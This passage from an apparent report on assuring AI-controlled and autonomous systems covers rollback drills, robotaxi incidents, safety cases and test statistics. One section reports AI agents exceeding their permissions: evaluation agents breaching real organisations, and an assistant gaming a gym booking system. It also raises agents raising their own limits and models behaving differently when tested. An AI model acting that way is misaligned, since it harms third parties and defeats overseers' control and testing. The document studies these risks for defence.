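These results are useful for design but come mostly from simulations whose builders knew the system's equations. Lu and colleagues found only 30 relevant papers from 2014 to 2023 in the venues they searched, and noted that far more research covers detection. An owner who cites one of these methods still has to show that it works on the actual plant.

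### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed Windows computers running its Falcon software. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had reached about 8.5 million devices, by Microsoft's estimate.

Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that had not yet received it. Many of the others crashed each time they started, before they could download the correction. Staff often had to go to each machine, start it in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed its recovery key, and some organisations had stored those keys on computers that had crashed too. CrowdStrike's chief executive said that more than 97 per cent of installations of the affected type were back online by 25 July, six days later.

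The physical consequences continued after individual machines were repaired. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crews and aircraft were in the wrong places and its crew-scheduling software could not catch up.

The CrowdStrike case involved neither an attack nor a learned controller, so it can't show how often AI systems fail, but it is strong evidence about rollback. The supplier found the fault and withdrew the update in 78 minutes, and most of the delay came afterwards. A plan that measures only the supplier's withdrawal time would miss that later delay. CrowdStrike had sent the file to all its customers at once, and later said it would release such files in stages. The water works limited its damage to 100 cubic metres partly by trying the new version on one line.

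An owner can turn this case into a test in which staff make the agent's computer fail to start, then restore it without using that computer, its network connection or any password stored on it.

### Drills and manual operation

Until staff have tried a rollback plan, they cannot be sure that the backup will load, that the valve will open or that the night shift knows the procedure. A drill can test each of these and measure how long recovery takes. The water works could inject a fault on one line while its output goes to the holding basin, and record when the engineer noticed, when the dose was correct again and when the old model was running. Some drills should include a corrupted backup or an absent engineer, because an attacker may tamper with the backup and a fault may occur while the engineer is on holiday.

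Survey evidence suggests that many plants have not done this. In 2026, SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode, without central control software, for more than 48 hours. In *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren’t so sure*, Zorz (2026) reports that 15 per cent said they could, 34 per cent said they were partially capable, and 40 per cent did not know. The last figure is the most worrying, because those respondents could have found out by running a drill.

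Their security leaders were far more confident. Asked about a complete compromise of the office network, 38 per cent expected to run indefinitely on isolated industrial systems and 62 per cent expected to manage temporarily on manual controls. None expected reduced output or a halt. The questions differ, since having an isolated control system is not the same as having none. SANS also cautions that fewer leaders than practitioners took part. But only 14 per cent of the leaders reported routine technical testing. They also said office IT security staff must attend 83 per cent of their discussion-based exercises, compared with 58 per cent for plant managers and the engineers and operators who would run the equipment.

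Water utilities appear better prepared. According to the SANS Institute, 61 per cent of water facilities have tested and confirmed that they can operate manually, and 39 per cent can't or are unsure. The 61 per cent figure isn't comparable with the 15 per cent, which counts only plants that could keep operating safely for more than two days. A facility with enough staff to adjust valves by hand for one shift may not have enough rested staff by the third.

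Two days may not be enough, since almost one in five incidents in the SANS Institute (2025) survey took more than a month to fix fully. The longest shutdown in the 2026 survey lasted a year (Infosecurity Magazine, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, 2026).

Testing is associated with faster expected recovery. Among organisations that test their plans at least once a year and fully include industrial systems in them, 46 per cent said they could restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27 per cent of all respondents. These figures are respondents' predictions, and organisations that pay for annual tests probably also pay for spare parts and more staff, which could themselves speed recovery. Help Net Security's *Your security program knows about the firewall, but does it know about the elevator?* (2026) reports on a Honeywell survey about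 actual incidents, in which 42 per cent of organisations with a good inventory of their equipment were running again within six hours, compared with 25 per cent of those with a weaker one. The weaker group had only 91 members, and the survey can't show that the inventory caused the difference. A good inventory could plausibly help, though, because staff can't isolate a device they don't know about.

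In the SANS survey, 68 per cent of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk. The water works may depend on a single operator who learned to dose by hand before the agent was installed, so it should hold at least one drill on that person's day off.

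## Incidents: evidence from deployed systems

An incident can reveal faults that the planners of a recovery drill didn't think of, but investigators have to reconstruct the conditions, often from records that the operator holds. The physical cases below all involve driverless taxis. Their public record is unusually full because American companies must report crashes and safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

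### Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi moved right and braked hard, but hit her before it stopped. Under the control of its software, it then started to pull over out of traffic, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

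Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) says its cars were designed to pull over after many kinds of collision and stay still after others, depending on factors such as the point of impact and the apparent severity. The software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact. The engineering firm Exponent also found errors in locating the woman and the car itself, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

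The design assumed that the software could assess a collision accurately enough to determine whether the car should move or stay still. Pulling over makes sense after two cars scrape each other, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But pulling over with a person under the car harms that person. Although Cruise had added the manoeuvre as a safety measure, in terms of STPA, the hazard analysis method described earlier, it was a control action provided when unsafe.

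By the next morning, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its response. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise told some regulators early on only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, although it shared a video with NHTSA and the mayor's office on 3 October. The law firm found no intentional deception, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024). But Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but doesn't cover GM's.

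Cruise spent about three weeks searching past driving data and running simulations to see whether the fault could recur. Its driverless fleet kept running during this review, which ended on 23 October. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered an immediate suspension, as Just Auto reports, and the state's Public Utilities Commission also suspended Cruise's permits. Cruise paused the fleet on 26 October and recalled the software on all 950 vehicles in November. The affected versions dated back to October 2021, so the fault had apparently existed for two years before an unusual collision exposed it.

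Cruise said its updated software would have kept the car still on 2 October, and it planned to install the update before driverless service resumed. But NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025) reports that Cruise had ceased business operations by the time the agency closed its investigation in January 2025. The claim that the repair worked therefore rests mainly on the company's own analysis of an event it already knew about. A red-team retest that repeats only the original attack has the same weakness.

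### Waymo's taxis and school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the signals end. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sometimes stopped for such buses but then drove on too early.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to the combination of an old feature and a change to the taxis' predictions. The feature kept taxis from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the taxis predicted other road users' behaviour. The software then sometimes treated a waiting taxi as an obstruction to the bus and moved the taxi out of the way. Waymo had in effect assumed that an unchanged feature would keep behaving as before. Testing the new predictions alone might well have shown an improvement, so the version entry in a deployment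 envelope has to cover the whole combination of software.

The first known event took place on 22 September, shortly after Waymo installed the release widely. Waymo says its field monitoring identified the event. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause, and on 30 October a safety committee approved a correction outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed the correction between 5 and 17 November, so eight weeks passed between the first known event and the last updated car. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. In December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the correction.

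The school district in Austin, Texas, had asked Waymo to stop operating at pick-up and drop-off times. The district counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo's 5 November letter reassuring it about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of the taxis involved in those five may not yet have received the correction.

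That explanation can't apply to an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, an empty Waymo taxi was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The taxi sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

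In this case the software stopped correctly and requested help, but the human check failed. Even if Waymo's correction had removed the original fault, the taxi would still have passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and it later added a 25 March incident to the investigation, Talk1370 reports.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the update failed, because the period after it is much longer. For example, if taxis had passed eight buses in the eight weeks before the update and 12 in the 24 weeks after it, most of the violations would have come after the update even though the weekly rate had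 halved.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police don't cite every violation. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the review will also look for the causes of the later incidents. If remote assistants caused many of them, another change to the driving software may be the wrong remedy.

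### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its taxis operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes.

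The city submitted its own records in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and the two accounts differ about when the trouble began:

| Time | Waymo's account | City's records |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | First dark traffic lights detected | None |
| 2:20 p.m. | No notable problems at dark lights | Firefighters at the burning substation have to move a Waymo taxi |
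| 3 p.m. | Some cars return to depots because Waymo's own buildings have lost power | Dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline around this time |
| 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number | A stopped taxi blocks an ambulance sent out at 5:14 and delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 p.m. | Ride service suspended | City staff call again about the taxi blocking the ambulance |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Cars park or return to depots | Busiest period for reports of stopped taxis |

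The accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because the taxi at the substation may have stopped for a reason other than a dark traffic light. But they suggest that the number of confirmation requests, which Waymo used as its measure of trouble, rose well after its cars had begun to obstruct emergency crews.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation step during its early deployment. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the step worked in smaller power cuts, and taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day. The step relied on staff answering promptly, which is realistic when cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes many cars need help at once. To use invented figures, suppose assistants can answer ten requests a minute and 15 arrive. After half an hour, 150 requests are waiting, and a new one will take 15 minutes to reach the front.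 Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how many remote operators it has relative to its fleet, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

The same surge slowed Waymo's answers to emergency services. Dispatchers called its hotline 31 times, totalling two hours and 36 minutes, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had already made five calls to the hotline without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

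Waymo says that over 96 per cent of the stops ended when the taxi drove on by itself, and that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Someone had to collect the remaining cars, about 60, including some parked out of the way. Most of the stops were minor individually, but robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, suggests that a system that treats each car as independent may have difficulty clearing such a jam. Neither moving nor staying still is a safe state in all circumstances, since Cruise's car caused harm by moving when it should have stayed still, and Waymo's cars caused harm by staying still.

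Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. The alert would probably have led to an earlier suspension, but it might not have helped the firefighters at 2:20, when the number of requests was still normal. Waymo has also added a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need less help. California now requires operators to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

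### Floods and construction zones

Two of Waymo's 2026 recalls involve the problem of detecting the edge of an operational design domain, because taxis entered conditions they should have avoided. On faster roads, a taxi that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane might slow down but not stop, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). According to NHTSA, taxis could also enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed.

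While engineers worked on the software, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could drive. It tightened its weather limits and updated its maps for the first fault, and restricted freeway driving for the second. A car can check from a map whether it is on a freeway, but to avoid construction zones it has to recognise cones, signs and closed lanes, which Waymo's cars had failed to do.

Waymo's problems with flooded streets and freeways both returned. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that another taxi drove into a flooded street in Atlanta after an update to deal with flooding, and that Waymo paused service in San Francisco in November 2026 because taxis were stalling in the water. Waymo had stopped using freeways in May and resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 11 November the California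 DMV barred it from every freeway in the state, after three taxis entered an active construction zone near Burlingame and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic.

CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV called the taxis "an imminent hazard to public safety" and that the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. Waymo also suspended freeway service in other states, but its taxis still operate on ordinary streets.

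### AI agents outside their authorised scope

In 2026, AI agents also exceeded their permissions on real computer networks. None of the cases below involved moving equipment.

From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. It then moved to contain them. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks.

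On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. It then halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes a news report of a much smaller case, in which an ordinary user's AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. The user had not explicitly approved this. ASD treats this as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user intended.

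The incidents are good evidence that agents can cross a boundary enforced mainly by instructions or by a faulty network configuration, and that the agents' owners may be slow to notice. They also make it more plausible that an agent would file a maintenance ticket to raise its own dosing limit, as in the earlier example. They can't show how often a plant's agent would do this, because the OpenAI and Anthropic agents were being tested on their ability to attack computers, which is very different from the routine work of setting a chlorine dose.

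Physical equipment can leave less time to respond, but it can also make harm easier to detect. Nine days passed between the start of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's finding, whereas the water works has about 15 minutes to stop an overdose. A chlorine sensor detects an overdose directly, so the conventional controller can take over before anyone knows the cause. Digital intrusions often have no single measurement like this.

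### What incident records leave out

The number of known incidents depends partly on whether anyone records them. The school bus in the January incident had cameras that record passing vehicles. A district without such cameras might report no violations even if taxis passed its buses illegally. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation, it thought similar incidents had very likely happened before, given how far Waymo's taxis had driven. During the power cut, San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The city believes the true number was much higher, because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork.

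Operators also choose what to disclose. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first withheld the number of stalled taxis as a trade secret. Waymo released the number three weeks later but continued to claim that other data was confidential. The city still lacks data on where each taxi stopped and for how long, which it needs to plan for an earthquake.

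A published count can change meaning as people repeat it. SFCTA's summary of a March hearing says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo reported 1,593 stops by at most 829 taxis, or about two stops per taxi.

A count of incidents also needs a measure of exposure, such as miles driven, to show whether a system is becoming more dangerous. Accidents involving Waymo's taxis in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

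Miles aren't always the right measure, however. Waymo's taxis received 12 school-bus citations within about seven weeks. At roughly two million miles a week, that is one citation for every 1.2 million miles, but most of those miles involved no stopped school bus. The citation rate would be 1.2 per cent of encounters if the taxis met 1,000 such buses, and 0.012 per cent if they met 100,000. Waymo's recall filing doesn't give the number of encounters.

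Near misses are the hardest incidents to count, because nobody has to call the police or an ambulance. NHTSA's investigation of Cruise is a rare source of data on them. The agency analysed 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of those conflicts ended in a collision with a pedestrian, and three caused injury. That is more than 200 recorded conflicts for each collision. The reports aren't a complete count, because Cruise selected them and its software may have missed some of the pedestrians its vehicles endangered.

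## Combining the evidence, and how far it reaches

An incident record, a red-team result or a rollback drill supports only part of a claim about a system. In an assurance case, the owner writes down how the parts fit together so that someone else can look for gaps. Engineers call an assurance case about safety a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three elements of an assurance case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a test result, record or other artefact that establishes a fact. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports the main claim.

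### A case for the water works

The top claim for the invented water works is the one set out earlier, that an outsider without plant credentials cannot bring the water above 4.0 mg/L under the stated conditions. A short case might divide the claim as follows, with invented results:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The outsider can affect the chlorine only through the agent's set-points and tickets | Threat model: two teams worked separately and found no other route |
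| False reports don't push the water above the limit | Red-team test: 300 attacks on a simulated plant, none of which succeeded |
| No ticket can raise the dosing limit | Access review: a search of all permissions after the maintenance service lost its right to change the limit |
| A wrong dose triggers a handover in time | Monitoring: six alarm tests, in which the slowest response took 13 of the 15 minutes allowed |
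| A false report doesn't stay in the agent's memory after a rollback | Rollback drill: staff restored the files and memory, and the agent then dosed normally |

The case also rests on assumptions, such as that the pump's controller still rejects set-points above 3.0 mg/L.

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want each step of the argument to be deductive, meaning that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. The first sub-claim, that a list of routes is complete, makes this difficult. In the drone wargame described earlier, the defenders had anticipated only ten of the attackers' 21 attacks. When a step has such a gap, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding an explicit sub-claim that something is missing, so that nobody forgets the gap.

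### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why the argument might fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types by what they challenge:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. For example, a hand test of the water shows 4.2 mg/L.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. For example, the red team's simulated pump adds chlorine more slowly than the real one.
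- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the reasoning, so that the conclusion could be false even if the evidence is sound. For example, all 300 attacks were versions of one false report.

The water works has an unresolved defeater, because its technician still calibrates both chlorine probes with the same solution. If the solution is faulty, a false contamination report could cause an overdose without setting off an alarm. The top claim could therefore be false even if all five pieces of evidence in the table are accurate.

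Under Assurance 2.0, the owner must show that a defeater is mistaken, change the system or the case to deal with it, or accept it openly as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds that a case fails if it has a significant doubt that nobody can remove or reduce, and notes that Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to decide how much doubt is too much. The water works doesn't need to accept this doubt, because it could use a separate calibration supply for each probe. Until it does, it has not established its top claim.

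*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for such doubts, or "defeaters". For example, a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind could fail if there is unexpected turbulence higher up. A card records who found the defeater and how, which version of the system it concerns, what the owner did about it, what risk remains and which events should prompt another look. The design draws on 46 papers, but the team has tried it only in two case studies of its own, so it's too early to say whether reviewers who use the cards find more flaws.

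### How much each piece of evidence weighs

Evidence can fit a claim and still be almost worthless, because it would fit equally well if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend comparing the two possibilities. One measure, from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, is:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Here P(e | c) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

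Suppose the claim is that the water works' monitor detects overdoses. A month without alarms might have a 95 per cent chance if the monitor works and a 98 per cent chance if it is broken, since overdoses are rare and a broken monitor raises fewer false alarms. The measure is then −0.02, so the owner learns almost nothing from the quiet month. Suppose instead that staff test the monitor with an over-chlorinated sample and the alarm sounds. This result might have a 98 per cent chance if the monitor works and a 5 per cent chance if it is broken, which gives 0.90. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough judgments to numbers like these, but with either approach the owner has to consider what a broken monitor would have done.

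Confidence also falls as an argument gets longer. If the owner is 95 per cent sure of each of the five sub-claims, and they are independent, confidence in the top claim is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 77 per cent. If they are not independent, the owner can add the five doubts of 5 per cent to get a total doubt of at most 25 per cent. Both calculations assume that the sub-claims imply the top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Graydon and Holloway of 12 more elaborate methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments, all of which could produce implausible results.

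### The Nimrod and paper safety

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling because leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case that took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his verdict that the Nimrod's safety case was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he said that 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly closed off or mitigated. The aircraft's manufacturers had written the case without involving the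 people who flew and maintained it, and officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case also seem to have known their conclusion in advance. The review found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave called the wider problem "paper safety", in which people produce more and more documents and nobody examines the equipment. He complained that people wrote safety cases to argue that a system was safe when they should have examined why it might not be, and that auditors checked the process but not the substance.

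Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, goes further and objects to basing regulation on safety cases. In a message to an engineers' mailing list, Leveson (2014) gave confirmation bias as her first reason. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and she thought most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect. In a second message, she argued that a company following a prescribed process cannot choose which information to give the regulator or leave out unfavourable evidence.

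That is an advantage of prescribed processes, but they don't remove the problem. Analysts can follow every step of a hazard analysis and still record only the hazards they already know how to handle. Haddon-Cave found people completing safety cases mechanically to satisfy the rules, and they could do the same with any other compulsory procedure. He still considered safety cases invaluable when used properly. He wanted operators and maintainers to have a major role in writing them, and proposed calling them "risk cases". The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years On from Haddon-Cave* (2014).

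Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases but accept that confirmation bias is a credible objection. They reject the criticism that engineers produce safety cases only at the end of development. That criticism may be fair for AI, though. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that safety cases for the most advanced AI models concentrate too much on tests of the finished product. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that testing is only one step in the argument for their safety.

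Assurance 2.0 responds directly to the charge of confirmation bias. Its users must search for defeaters and record how they handled each one. They can also ask a second team to write a countercase arguing that the top claim is false, which needs only one strong defeater to succeed. At the water works, a second team told to argue that an outsider *can* cause an overdose would have good reason to examine how the technician calibrates the probes.

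These rules would have made the Nimrod case harder to approve, since an unresolved defeater blocks the conclusion. But officials who signed off a case with open risks might also have signed off one with open defeaters. The 2020 manifesto reports its creators' experience of training engineers and managers, and leaves a proper evaluation for later. The rules also conflict somewhat with Haddon-Cave's advice to keep cases short, because recording every doubt and reply makes a case longer. He had seen argument diagrams that were yards long. The best protection is probably to involve people who know the plant and gain nothing from its approval, whatever notation they use.

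### What 300 clean trials exclude

The second sub-claim in the water works' case rests on 300 attacks that all failed. Suppose each attack has the same unknown chance *p* of pushing the simulated water above the limit, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that all 300 attacks fail is then (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. If *p* were 2 per cent, that chance would be about 0.2 per cent. If *p* were 0.1 per cent, it would be 74 per cent, so the tests can't rule that rate out.

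The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean series would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.0099

The bound is therefore about 1 per cent per trial. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives a quick estimate. If the attackers had succeeded once in the 300 trials, the bound would have risen to about 1.6 per cent.

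A rate of 1 per cent seems low, but equipment runs for a long time. If one trial stood for one day of operation, the chance of at least one failure in *d* days would be 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*d*</sup>. With *p* at the upper bound, it grows like this:

| Period of operation | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 1% |
| 7 days | 7% |
| 30 days | 26% |
| 90 days | 59% |
| 365 days | 97% |

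These figures show what the data do not rule out. They are not a forecast, because the true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero. The owner also has to justify treating one trial as equivalent to one day, since attackers might do nothing on most days and then submit a hundred false reports on another.

This calculation assumes that the trials are independent of each other, and that the days of operation are too. If the red team made its 300 attacks by rewording 20 basic reports, and the rewording made no difference to the agent, it effectively ran only 20 trials, and the upper bound would be 14 per cent per trial. Days of operation may not be independent either. If the agent has a flaw that attackers can exploit every time, the danger depends mainly on whether an attacker finds it, and the smooth growth in the table is misleading.

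More testing lowers the bound, but slowly. The water works would need about 109,000 clean trials to rule out a chance of failure above 1 per cent over a year. At one real day per trial, that would take roughly 300 years.

### Why testing alone can't show very low failure rates

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined how far a record of failure-free operation can support a prediction. As Bloomfield and Rushby summarise the result in their later report on AI systems, if a system has run for *n* hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another *n* hours without failing.

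The same reasoning gives a prediction for the water works. If every value of *p* was equally plausible before the tests, then after *n* clean trials the chance of at least one failure in the next *m* is *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1). After 300 clean trials, the chance of at least one failure in the next 30 is 9 per cent. This is lower than the 26 per cent in the table because it averages over all possible failure rates, whereas the table uses the highest rate consistent with the tests.

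Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion about testing. They also argued that engineers can't avoid the problem by building several versions of a program separately and letting them vote. Voting would make joint failures very rare if the versions failed independently, but in their view nobody can assume independence, and confirming it by experiment would take about as long as testing the whole system for the very low failure rate.

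Kalra and Paddock (2016) worked out the equivalent for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years.

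Large commercial fleets have since made that distance more practical. At two million miles a week, the figure used earlier for Waymo's taxis, a fleet would cover 275 million miles in about two years and eight months. But the operator would almost certainly change the software many times in that period, so the miles would not all be evidence about one system. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, came from a single release.

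### Adding what engineers already know

The 50–50 result applies when nothing else is known about the system, but engineers usually know something about its design. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with test results, using pessimistic assumptions about the rest. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of engineers who are 95 per cent confident, from examining the design, that a system has no faults. After *n* hours without a failure, they can expect another 10*n* without one.

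A simplified version shows how much the starting confidence matters. Let θ be the owner's confidence, before any tests, that the failure is impossible. If it is possible, let its chance per trial be *p*. After *n* clean trials, the chance of a failure in the next *m* is:

(1 − θ) [(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*+*m*</sup>] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

Nobody knows *p*, so the owner uses whichever value gives the worst result. With 300 clean trials and a year of 365 further trials, the answers are:

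| Confidence before testing | Highest chance of failure in a year |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 19% |

Both figures are far below 97 per cent, although the test data are the same. The improvement comes from the starting confidence, so the owner needs separate grounds for that confidence. The test results can't provide those grounds, because the calculation would then count them twice. The grounds are weak for the water works' agent but stronger for the pump's controller and the conventional backup, whose rules engineers can read, so the method suits those parts better.

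Bloomfield and Rushby also describe bootstrapping, in which operators extend their confidence one period at a time. A new aircraft system needs a very low failure rate over its lifetime, but only a few copies fly in its first year. Operators might need confidence in 100,000 hours of operation for that year, which would require only 10,000 hours of testing if the tenfold rule holds. Experience from the first year then helps support confidence in the second.

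Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless cars, has criticised bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby say he accepts bootstrapping when engineers start with justified confidence in the design. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that early users face a higher estimated risk than later ones, but consider this ethical as long as the early risk is tolerable.

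Bootstrapping also requires the future to resemble the past. Bloomfield and Rushby list things that could break this assumption, including software updates, greater exposure to attack and the gradual build-up of stored data. All three could affect the water works. Its agent stores notes as it works, so even without updates, the agent running on day 300 differs from the one the red team tested with an empty memory.

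### Why security is harder

In a statistical test of reliability, engineers choose inputs at random from the conditions the system will meet in use, but attackers choose theirs deliberately. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of false report, and one of them causes an overdose. A red team that tries 300 reports at random has a 74 per cent chance of missing it. The bound of 1 per cent per trial would still be correct, because a random report causes an overdose only once in 1,000 attempts on average, but an attacker who finds the dangerous report can use it every time.

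A skilled red team improves on random testing by learning from each failure, as an attacker would. Its 300 attempts may reveal more about the system, but they are no longer independent trials with a fixed chance of success, so the bound no longer strictly applies. The owner has to choose between a test that supports the calculation and one that resembles a real attack, or pay for both. Even a good red team can show only what it could do with its skills, time and tools.

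Models may also behave differently when tested, as AISI cautioned about its simulation of supply-chain attacks. Suppose the water works' agent recognised the simulated plant in 270 of the 300 trials and behaved more carefully in those. Only the other 30 would be evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and they would give an upper bound of 9.5 per cent per trial. The owner may have no way to tell which 30 they were. Using recordings from the real plant should make the test harder to recognise. Relying on protections that work however the agent behaves also helps.

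Even minor-looking changes to a system or its surroundings can matter. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) ran 33,924 simulated games in which three AI agents had to contribute to a shared fund. When the contributions fell short, a rule determined which agent, if any, was eliminated. Changing the rule while keeping the same models changed the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points.

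Changing the model while keeping the rule also had large effects. The rule that eliminated the agent with the most resources was the safest of the five for Gemini 3 Pro, with 9 per cent of agents eliminated, and the least safe for Claude Haiku 4.5, with 58 per cent. These were abstract games, so the percentages can't be used to predict accidents in a plant. They are good evidence that a safety result for one model and set of rules may not carry over to another.

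### Which changes make evidence expire

Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto explains why old evidence can lose all its value. In their example, engineers had checked a tool that judges test results, but only on the previous version of a system, and some requirements had since changed. Without knowing more about the tool, they had no evidence of how well it would judge results against the changed requirements.

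An owner can therefore ask what each piece of evidence depended on and whether that has changed. For the water works, the answers might be:

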